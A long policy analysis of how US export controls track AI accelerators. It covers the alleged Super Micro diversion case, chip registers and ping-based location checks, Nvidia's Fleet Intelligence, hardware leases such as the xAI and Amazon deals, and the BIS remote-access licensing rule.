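A US prosecution that began in March 2026 shows how counting boxes can fail. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announces charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors charged each man with conspiring to violate the export control statute, to smuggle goods out of the country and to defraud the United States. The first count carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each.

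According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, nominally for its own use, and many of them went on to China without a licence. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The department's announcement gives no count of accelerators. At an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight accelerators, $510 million would have bought 1,700 servers containing 13,600 accelerators.

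Prosecutors allege that the defendants had non-working replicas with serial number labels ready for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, after the real servers had left. They say some of the same replicas were displayed again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December 2025. The Justice Department does not say whether the replicas fooled either group of inspectors. But if the allegations are true, anyone who checked the labels against a list would have found matching serial numbers. Replicas can't run a program or sign a random number with an H100's key, so testing whether a few of the accelerators worked would have exposed them.

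Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the court is to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027 and had scheduled Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court. Sun's plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw or Chang. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

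In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors charged eight people in August 2026 over the resale to China of 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300, or 1,040 accelerators if each server held eight. Before the servers arrived, Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to see the data center where the buyer was supposed to install them. According to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, prosecutors say a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch concealed from these reviewers that the space could not support 130 such machines. One defendant, a project manager at the data center, denies the charge. He told the court that his company was like a landlord and that customers in the industry often move their servers.

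### Registers and inventories

A register of individual accelerators would solve the counting problem most directly. An investigator who found an H100 in Shenzhen could look up its last declared holder without going to the manufacturer. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the Act should make the Commerce Department's optional record of exported chips and their users mandatory, partly because governments could later use it to verify an AI treaty.

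BIS doesn't require individual chips to be identified even where its testing is strictest. Under its January 2026 rule on sales to China, an American laboratory has to test the chips before shipment, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory may test a representative sample of a batch. Sampling is sensible for a performance test, because chips of one design perform alike, but it leaves no list of which chips went to whom. A register would also need entries for repairs, scrapped units and modules moved between servers, and its accuracy would depend on the honesty of the people filing it.

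On-site inventories are a way to check the declarations. The version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the end user's approved site as a chip security mechanism in its own right. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that a dishonest company with notice of a visit can prepare for it. The Super Micro allegations support the objection, since prosecutors say the replicas were prepared before the inspectors came. Unannounced visits would help, but the method of inspection matters at least as much.

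An inspector can often detect replica servers by testing whether a small random sample works. If half of the 100 servers in a warehouse were replicas and he tested ten at random, the chance that all ten would be genuine is about one in 1,700. If only ten of the 100 were replicas, he would miss them all about a third of the time with ten tests and a tenth of the time with 20. An eight-H100 server can draw around 10 kilowatts, and few warehouses have the power and cooling to run even one, so he might have to send the sample to a data center. He could also reasonably ask why the company had left such expensive machines in their boxes.

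### Location checks

Ping-based location checks use signal timing instead of a visit to limit where a chip could be. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends a signal to the accelerator and measures how long it takes to receive a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If an H100 in Osaka answers a landmark in Tokyo within 8 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,200 kilometres from Tokyo, which rules out Shanghai, about 1,750 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer but cannot make it seem nearer. A slow answer does not prove that the chip has moved, since network congestion can also cause delay.

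This method solves the problem of the unit because it checks each accelerator separately. A hall with 800 H100s should produce 800 different signatures, however many servers they are in. Developers have already demonstrated it on H100s. Transformer cites estimates from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars, and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These sums are small compared with the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. But the estimates come from researchers who favour the method, and nobody has used it across a whole industry.

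A chip that is in a crate or has failed does not respond to queries, so a missing response may mean that the chip is in storage, under repair or diverted. Even a successful response does not show who owns the chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, replied in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm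 his account.

Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, and a company can honestly say something is possible while its trade association doubts that every manufacturer could do it by a deadline. A more basic problem with the objection is that the drafted bill would let the Commerce Department choose facility inspections or company attestations instead of pings, and neither needs new technology. Transformer reports a separate argument against the Act that is harder to answer: foreign governments may distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, although delay-based checks need no remote "kill switch" and don't expose the user's data.

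### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's remarks, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, a form of tracking. It had begun on a smaller scale earlier that month. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must enrol before they can become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia says that the software now covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that its staff will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

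The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, says that the operator can see each of its machines and the location of each GPU, and that the software can't disable a chip. The location estimate may work the same way as the ping. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia could infer a chip's country from how long the chip takes to communicate with the company's servers.

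Jacobs judged the original, voluntary version unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to take part. The new requirement addresses this problem for honest neoclouds and those that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but it does less to stop a front company that plans to disappear after one large order. Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not given a starting date or said exactly how location will be verified during audits.

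If the Japanese company rents out computing, it would probably count as a neocloud and have to install the program. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers cryptographic attestation only for the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the 800 H100s in Osaka, Nvidia would therefore depend on readings from a program that the customer runs, even though the H100 can sign for its own identity.

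If the company then sold the 100 servers to another Japanese operator, its inventory in Fleet Intelligence would fall by 800 chips, and the buyer's would rise by 800 if the buyer also had to enrol. Someone who could see both accounts might work out that the servers had been sold. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. It has presented the tool as a way for customers to prove where their equipment is when BIS audits them, but BIS would still have to know which company to audit.

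## Leased hardware: possession without ownership

If the Japanese company leased out its 100 servers instead of selling them, another firm could run all 800 accelerators while the company remained their legal owner. Under a lease, the owner (the lessor) lets another party (the lessee) hold and use the hardware for an agreed period in return for rent. Leasing suits AI companies because accelerators are expensive and age quickly. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that in August Nvidia and six financial institutions launched platforms to attract more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. Some of that money may pay for leased chips. The $500 billion is a target, and Perera (2026) points out in *The Continuity Stack* that the parties had signed only memorandums of understanding.

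### Lease types

In an operating lease, the lessee uses the hardware for part of its useful life and then returns it. A finance lease works much like buying in instalments. US accounting rules treat a lease as a finance lease if it meets any of several conditions, such as that title passes at the end, the lessee is reasonably certain to use an option to buy, or the term covers the major part of the hardware's remaining life. Accountants often take "major part" to mean 75 per cent.

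The same three-year lease can be an operating lease or a finance lease, depending on the age of the servers. Antena 3's *Amazon vrea să vândă investitorilor cipuri Nvidia* reports that Amazon expects each series of chips to stay in use for at least five years. If new servers last five years, a three-year lease covers 60 per cent of their life and would normally be an operating lease. If the Japanese company's H100s are already two years old, the same lease covers all of their remaining life and would normally be a finance lease.

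In a sale-and-leaseback, a company sells hardware that it already uses and immediately rents it back. A special-purpose company, which investors set up for a single deal, borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to one user under either kind of lease.

| Arrangement | Before the lease | During the term | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating lease | The lessor has title, possession and control | The lessor keeps title; the lessee has possession and control | Possession and control go back to the lessor |
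| Finance lease | The supplier or the lessor has all three | The lessor has title; the lessee has possession and control | The lessee often takes title, and the hardware stays where it is |
| Sale-and-leaseback | The user has all three | The investor has title; the user keeps possession and control | The user buys the hardware back, renews the lease or gives the hardware up |
| Special-purpose company | The manufacturer or a dealer has all three | The special-purpose company has title; the user has possession and control | The user buys or renews, or the company sells to somebody else |

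A lessee's control is limited, since the contract may forbid moving or subletting the servers. But in all four arrangements, someone other than the title holder runs the chips during the term.

### xAI's chips

The best-documented special-purpose arrangement supplies xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Musk's xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (TechRepublic, October 2025), citing a Bloomberg report, described a plan to raise about $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt. A special-purpose company would buy Nvidia processors and lease them to xAI for five years, with the chips as collateral for the debt. Nvidia would put in nearly $2 billion.

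At least part of this plan went ahead. According to an announcement in tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing for a fund run by another investment firm, Valor Equity Partners. The money supported Valor's $5.4 billion purchase of equipment, including Nvidia GB200s, for lease to an xAI subsidiary. The lease is "triple net", which generally means that the lessee pays taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent.

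SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Because Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board, SpaceX had to disclose the equipment leases between Valor and xAI in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its share offering. The filing lists three leases with payments of $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million, for a total of about $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. The lessees had paid about $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026. crypto.news' *SpaceX related party maze puts Valor and Musk in creditors spotlight* dates the leases to October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026.

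The filing describes the goods only as "computing and related equipment", so the number of chips has to be estimated. The cloud company Modal puts a Grace Blackwell unit, which has two accelerators and one ordinary processor, at $60,000 to $70,000. At the lower price, $5.4 billion would buy at most 90,000 units, or 180,000 accelerators. The true number must be smaller because the purchase also included other equipment.

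Even specialists can't easily tell who owns these chips. IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again* reported that the company that Valor was funding would buy chips for xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists SpaceXAI, the merged company's AI business, as the owner of the chips there, and Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as their users. If the leased chips are in that building, SpaceXAI leases some of the chips it is listed as owning. A directory of legal owners, like the one Shavit proposed, would list Valor's fund for those chips and could miss all three companies that use them.

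Under US accounting rules, a sale-and-leaseback does not count as a sale if the buyer never gains control of the hardware. The seller keeps the hardware on its books and records the money as a loan. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* indicates that SpaceX treated some of the Valor leases this way. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*, a less established source, puts the resulting debt at about $9 billion and says that SpaceX's auditor insisted on the treatment because the xAI subsidiary had kept operational control. If so, the auditor considered who controlled the hardware, not just who held title to it, as an authority interested in training runs would have to.

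SpaceX has since arranged a larger lease. Under a commitment of 24 October 2026, an Apollo-managed entity will buy Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and lease them to SpaceX in batches, each for five to five and a quarter years, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* reports that Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes on 20 November to pay for the equipment, and that the leases should start when it arrives in the first half of 2027. The financial firms have not disclosed the number of processors, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*.

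### Nvidia's lease from Lambda

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent its own chips from Lambda, a cloud company in which it had invested. The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips* describes a four-year, $1.3 billion deal for 10,000 servers and a $200 million contract for 8,000 more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia signs $1.5 billion deal with cloud startup Lambda* gives the same sums but puts the total at 18,000 GPUs rather than servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the first account would imply 126,000 more GPUs than the second.

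Judging by the price, the 10,000 units are more likely to be single GPUs than eight-GPU servers. At $1.3 billion over four years, each unit rents for $32,500 a year, or about $3.70 an hour, which is believable for one advanced GPU. If each unit were an eight-GPU server, the rent would be about 46 cents an hour per GPU, and Lambda would collect $1.3 billion for hardware that had cost it $3 billion, assuming $300,000 a server.

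This deal differs from the sale-and-leaseback in the table, although press reports call it a leaseback. Nvidia had sold the chips as ordinary product sales, and Lambda, a cloud company, presumably keeps and runs them while Nvidia gets the computing. The contract is therefore closer to cloud rental than to a hardware lease. iTiger's *NVIDIA Invests $1.5 Billion to Rent GPU Servers* reports that Nvidia's own researchers use such capacity and that Nvidia also subleases some to companies developing AI. By August 2026 Lambda was borrowing $917 million to buy more Nvidia chips, again with Nvidia as the customer (The Next Web).

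### A three-year lease in Japan

Suppose the Japanese company leases all 100 servers for three years to another Japanese firm, which moves them to its own building and runs them there. A register of legal owners would still list the 800 accelerators under the first company's name. The lessee, which can now use about 12.7 million TPP, might not appear in it.

A location check would show the move only if the servers went far enough. Osaka is about 400 kilometres from Tokyo, so if the chips began answering a Tokyo landmark within one millisecond, they must have left Osaka. If they moved only ten kilometres across Osaka, the minimum answer time would change by less than a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary network delay would hide. The authority would see 800 chips stop answering for a few days and then come back, as they might after a power failure.

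Under the EAR, the lease is a transfer (in-country) because the lessee replaces the company as end user. US firearms law explicitly lists leasing as a type of transfer, whereas the EAR definition covers a lease only if it changes who uses the item or how. As with a resale in Japan, a lease to an ordinary local firm needs neither a licence nor a report, but a lease to a Chinese group's subsidiary needs a licence.

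A lessee could also take over the hall, the staff and the administrator passwords while the servers stay in their racks. Title and location would not change, so neither a register of owners nor a location check would reveal the lease. The lease is still a transfer under the EAR, but again BIS would receive no notice. Nvidia might learn of the change if the new operator enrolled the chips in its own Fleet Intelligence account. A government that wanted to know would have to require the lessor or the lessee to report the lease.

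In Johor, by contrast, the five-country rule would apply to the same lease. A Malaysian company that leased its servers to the local subsidiary of an American group would avoid the licence requirement if the monthly §743.10 report reached BIS. The report's fields, as National Law Review lists them, include neither the length of a lease nor the holder of title, so BIS could not tell the lease from a sale. When the lease ended, the American subsidiary would return the servers to a company with no American parent. On the plain wording, if the owner meant to run them again, the return would be a second transfer, and the owner would need a licence to recover its own property unless an exception applied. A careful lessor should settle that risk before signing.

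### When only title moves

A leaseback reverses the errors. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon plans to transfer about $8 billion worth of Grace Blackwell chips to a special-purpose company and lease them back. Outside investors would buy the company's debt and a 10 per cent equity stake. The chips and the new debt would both be off Amazon's balance sheet. Amazon declined to comment, and talks with investors were still under way in early October 2026.

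Using Modal's prices, Deutscher estimates that the deal covers 114,000 to 133,000 chips. At two accelerators per chip, that is about 229,000 to 267,000 accelerators. Deutscher's account of the Financial Times report puts them in five data centers, while Antena 3's account of the same report puts them in more than a dozen across five US states. Both say that Amazon already leases some of the chips, so a register of title should have listed someone other than Amazon as the owner of those chips all along.

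If the deal closed, such a register would record a change of owner for roughly a quarter of a million accelerators, although all of them would have stayed in place. Amazon's holdings would seem to shrink, and a company that probably has no employees would become one of the larger chip owners in the country. An official who added up computing power by owner would underestimate what Amazon could train. The same leaseback in Japan would not be a transfer under the EAR.

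A register should still include leasebacks, because the title holder decides where the hardware goes if the operator defaults or the lease ends. A sensible entry would record the new owner and state that the operator has not changed.

Special-purpose companies also make it harder to name an ultimate parent. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* reports that an entity called Saturn Funding Trust will raise the money and pass it to a second entity, which will buy the chips and lease them. The noteholders are creditors and do not ordinarily control either entity. Someone asked to name the second entity's ultimate parent might give a trustee, the manager that runs it or nobody, and its headquarters may be only a law firm's address. BIS's restrictions on Chinese and other restricted-country companies depend on a company's ultimate parent and headquarters, which are much easier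 to establish for the lessee.

### Subleases, early termination and options to buy

A lessee that subleases the hardware changes the end user without the owner's involvement. If the Japanese lessee subleases 50 of the servers to a third firm, the register of title still lists the original company, two steps away from the firm using the chips. In a country where such a transfer had to be reported, the lessee would have to report it, because it hands over the servers. The owner might learn of the transfer only if the lease required its consent.

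A change in the operator's customers can matter too, because BIS treats a data center's switch to a prohibited end use as a transfer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the switch needs BIS's authorization even if the current owner took no part in the original shipment. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement in writing. A lessor that takes delivery of the servers should therefore receive the notice, but a special-purpose company whose chips go straight to the lessee may not.

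Leases can end early, so any record of them is unreliable unless someone has to report when they end as well as when they begin. If the Japanese lessee ends its lease after 14 months, a register that assumes a three-year term will list the wrong operator for the remaining 22 months. Large AI contracts do allow early exits. Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street* reports that Meta can leave its lease of the Hyperion data center in Louisiana every four years if it makes the investors whole. According to SpaceWar, either side can end SpaceX's computing contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. The first contract covers a building and the second covers computing, but a chip lessor whose only user left would have a harder problem. It would have to quickly find a new user for hardware that loses value every month, and it might have no data center of its own where it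 could run the chips.

An option to buy has the opposite effect on the records. IBTimes UK calls the xAI arrangement "lease-to-own". If the Japanese lessee has a similar right and uses it after three years, title passes while the servers keep running as before. Under the EAR this change of title is not a transfer, but the register of title would show the lessee as a new holder of 800 accelerators it had already been using for three years. If the option price is a token sum, the lessor's title was little more than security for a loan from the start.

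### What lessors and lessees could report

Lessors can make a reasonable case for being left out. Many are financiers who have never seen the machines. Under a triple net lease, the lessee maintains and insures the hardware, and the lessor has no administrator account and cannot see the programs running on it. The money may come from insurers and pension funds, which Antena 3 names as likely investors in the Amazon deal. Requiring such investors to know who trains which models would be expensive, and lessors would presumably pass the cost on in higher rents. Lessees would also object to disclosing their customers' work.

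This argument is persuasive about use, but much less so about who has the chips and where they are. A lessor needs those facts to protect its investment. Perera, who examined the agreement behind an $8.5 billion loan to the cloud company CoreWeave, says the lenders rely on identified hardware, site access and control over the borrower's cash, among other things. His newsletter is one writer's reading of one loan, but the practice makes sense because a lender will struggle to seize collateral it can't identify. Equipment leases also commonly require the owner's consent before the lessee moves or sublets the equipment. A lessor with those terms could report the lessee's name and ultimate parent, the serial numbers, the site and the lease's end date from its own files.

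Some lessors already have export duties. The Japanese company in the example hands its own servers to a new end user and is the transferor under the EAR. According to Katten, BIS expects suppliers to get information on how a foreign data center screens its customers, and presumes that they know of a prohibited end use if the data center won't provide it and they go ahead without resolving the problem. When a special-purpose company only pays for chips, the manufacturer or dealer is normally the exporter. Even so, General Prohibition Ten forbids the company to keep financing chips once it knows of a violation connected with them.

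The most workable way to divide the reporting would be for the lessor to report the start and end of each lease, any move, and any sublease it approves, and for the lessee to report who operates the chips and who its largest customers are. For the Japanese company's lease, that might mean two filings from the lessor in three years. The lessee's report is harder to verify, and the lessor's own checks would not help much. A lessor has good reason to look for missing servers, because they are its collateral, but less reason to ask about a Chinese customer whose payments help the lessee pay the rent. Katten advises lenders to add export control checks to their underwriting and to widen the events that count as default. A lessor that followed this advice could take the servers back over a prohibited use, but it would lose the rent.

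## Rented computing: use without possession

The Japanese company could also keep all 100 servers in Osaka and rent out their computing over the internet. The customer would send programs and data to the servers and get the results back. It could train a model this way without receiving the hardware.

One of the two main ways operators sell computing is by renting out whole machines. The customer gets particular servers, usually for months or years, and the administrator passwords. It installs its own software, and the operator may see little besides power consumption and network traffic. This is close to a hardware lease, except that the servers stay in the operator's custody. A report could list the customer, dates and serial numbers as easily as it could for a lease.

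A customer that rents cloud computing by the hour might ask for 16 accelerators for an afternoon, and the operator's scheduling software assigns whichever 16 are free. By evening another customer may be using the same chips, so an authority would learn more from the total capacity on each customer's account than from a record of each chip.

BIS does not define "remote access" in its November 2026 rule. WilmerHale takes it to mean using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving hardware, software or technology, a reading that covers both kinds of rental.

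### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

For years BIS treated neither kind of rental as an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In a passage quoted by WilmerHale, BIS reasoned that a company supplying computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Similarly, BIS did not consider it an export to let a foreigner run software remotely on American servers if he couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

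From late 2023, a company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips even in a third country. But the rule did not expressly cover rented computing (National Law Review, 2026). In 2025, BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited China's access to rented computing.

A Chinese company that wanted 800 H100s in 2025 therefore needed a licence to have them delivered to Shenzhen, or to its own subsidiary in Tokyo. But it could apparently rent 800 legally from an operator in Osaka and run the same programs on them. Distance hardly hinders training, because the accelerators exchange most of their data with one another inside the data centre, and only the training data, the instructions and the finished model have to cross the border. A company that could rent accelerators this way had little reason to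 smuggle them.

BIS issued the Remote Access Rule to end this arrangement. The rule's Federal Register text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), argues that large amounts of rented computing can train and run models that help a foreign military or intelligence service, for example with weapons design or cyber-espionage. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

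### The licence requirement in §744.24

The rule adds §744.24 to the EAR. This section requires a company to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) covered items that it knows are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing to or for restricted-country companies. The covered items are chips under ECCN 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), computers under 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. The data center can be in any foreign country. No licence exception applies, and BIS decides applications case by case.

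Like the 2023 licence requirement, the control applies to customers that are headquartered in a restricted country or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. It therefore covers the Tokyo subsidiary of a Beijing group, but apparently not the Shanghai office of a German company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the control as also covering entities merely located in a restricted country, but BIS's own description mentions only headquarters.

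The words "to or for" extend the requirement to some indirect customers. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the words cover a data center whose unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them or provides models to such a company. If a German developer rents the Japanese company's 800 accelerators to run a chatbot, and a Chinese company subscribes to it, then on a literal reading some of that computing is "for" the Chinese company. It is unclear whether BIS would count all 800 accelerators or only the small share used to answer the subscriber's questions.

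TPP is a measure of speed, so the threshold limits how much capacity customers can use at once, not how long they use it. Renting 800 H100s for an hour exceeds it, but renting 700 for a year does not. This is odd for a rule concerned with training, because the amount of computing in a training run is speed multiplied by time. At 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed, 700 H100s could perform about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is a substantial amount, though a little under a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which BIS's 2024 proposal would have required notice of a training run.

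An operator that rents out whole machines can add up their TPP from the contract. If it rents out computing by the hour, it must decide whether to count the most a customer may request, the most the customer has used at one time, or an average. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers.

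The threshold is low compared with earlier US policy. National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to pass it, or 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s, so the number of chips needed falls with each generation. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but the 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s would draw only about one megawatt before cooling, at 10 kilowatts each.

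BIS adds up the capacity at "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's capacity between two buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes linked data centers as facilities connected by physical or digital networks that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If the Japanese company split its servers between Osaka and Fukuoka but ran them as one system, BIS would count all 800 accelerators. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

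Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid it by choosing not to find out for certain. The supplier must ask how the data center screens its customers, and that screening must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge until the supplier resolves the doubt. The Japanese company would face such questions if it ordered another 20 servers, even if all its customers were Japanese.

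These answers go to the supplier, which must be able to give them to BIS. The rule creates records about customers that BIS can demand but does not routinely receive. A dishonest data center may also give its supplier convincing false answers. The presumption doesn't help BIS detect these, because it covers only missing information.

**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed if the data center provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. An example is the software that chooses the next video on a social media site. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same security threat.

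H100s rented to rank shoes can also train a language model. If a Chinese retailer has rented whole machines and holds the passwords, the Japanese company may not notice the change. The definition excludes systems that generate new content, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exception does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. That could exclude a retailer that uses a language model to interpret shoppers' requests, even if shoppers see only a ranked list.

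### When a new customer counts as a transfer

BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer (in-country). A change of customer can therefore require a licence even if the chips stay in the same racks, with the same owner and operator. If §744.24 covered only new shipments, a data center could install chips for Japanese customers and rent them to a Chinese group a year later without a licence.

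BIS puts the duty to apply on the owner, the data center operator or whoever else makes the transfer. If the Japanese company runs its own servers, it would apply. If it had leased them out, the lessee would be the natural applicant because it chooses the customers. But BIS lists "owner" first, so a cautious lessor would want the lease to specify who applies.

A company that bought its H100s in 2024 might not know about this duty, because suppliers must give the written warning about later changes of use only when they ship without a licence on or after the rule's effective date (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

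The words "end use" in the definition of a transfer give BIS some support. But the Japanese company could reply that its servers provided computing to paying customers both before and after, so their end use didn't change. To answer that, BIS has to define the use by the customer's nationality as well as by the activity. The EAR already restrict chip sales according to where the buyer's parent is headquartered, but here BIS applies the idea to a buyer of services.

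Data centers that already served restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they provide a "significant volume" of computing and wish to continue. Filing an application by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides. BIS will be accepting comments on the rule until four weeks before the deadline.

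The provision is also legally awkward. BIS does not define "significant volume", although it probably means more than 12,000,000 TPP. If an operator keeps serving a customer it had before the rule, it has made no new shipment and changed no use, so it is hard to say what the licence would authorize. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the underlying prohibition. The stated penalty is that the data center may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that will need new accelerators in a few years.

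BIS makes a similar threat to governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also restrict the foreign companies involved. BIS needs these threats because it cannot send inspectors into a data hall in Osaka without Japan's consent.

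### Renting out the 800 accelerators

If the Japanese company rents all 800 H100s to one restricted-country company, it provides 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP, which exceeds the threshold. If it rents out only 750, it provides 11,874,000 TPP, which does not exceed the threshold. To rent out exactly 750, it would have to divide a server between customers, which is easier in an hourly cloud than in a contract for whole machines.

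The 750-accelerator rental may still need a licence under §744.23, the older "for an entity" control, because the customer would use more than half of the data center's computing. The table applies both provisions, assuming the 800 accelerators are all of the data center's computing capacity.

| Customer | Aggregate TPP | Over the §744.24 threshold? | More than half, under §744.23? |
|---|---|---|---|
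| One Chinese company rents 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes | Yes |
| One Chinese company rents 750 | 11,874,000 | No | Yes, 93.75 per cent |
| One Chinese company rents 400 | 6,332,800 | No | No, exactly half |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 each | 12,665,600 together | Unclear | No |
| A German company rents 800 for its own work | 0 that counts | No | No |

The fourth row is unclear because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes, BIS has not settled whether to add up the access of separate restricted customers. BIS's wording supports both readings, since its summary of the rule refers to computing supplied to "companies", while its description of the new control refers to "an entity". It seems safer for an operator to assume that customers' access is added up, because otherwise a group of cooperating Chinese companies could each rent just under the limit from the same hall.

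The answers under §744.23 depend on more than the customer's share. The accelerators must be covered items and the customer must have the necessary link to a restricted country, and both are true in the second row. Someone must also export, reexport or transfer (in-country) the accelerators "for" that customer, and have knowledge of this at the time. If the Japanese company had ordered the servers to fulfil a contract with the Chinese company, BIS could easily argue that the original shipment was for that customer.

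If the servers had already served Japanese customers for two years, the original shipment was not for the Chinese company in any ordinary sense, and BIS would have to argue that the new contract is a transfer for that company. BIS's statement about changes of use concerns the end use that §744.24 prohibits, and 750 accelerators fall below the threshold for that use. But the general definition of a transfer also includes a change of end user, and BIS calls the majority customer a "remote end user". BIS could argue on that basis that the new contract is a transfer, so a careful operator would ask BIS before signing it.

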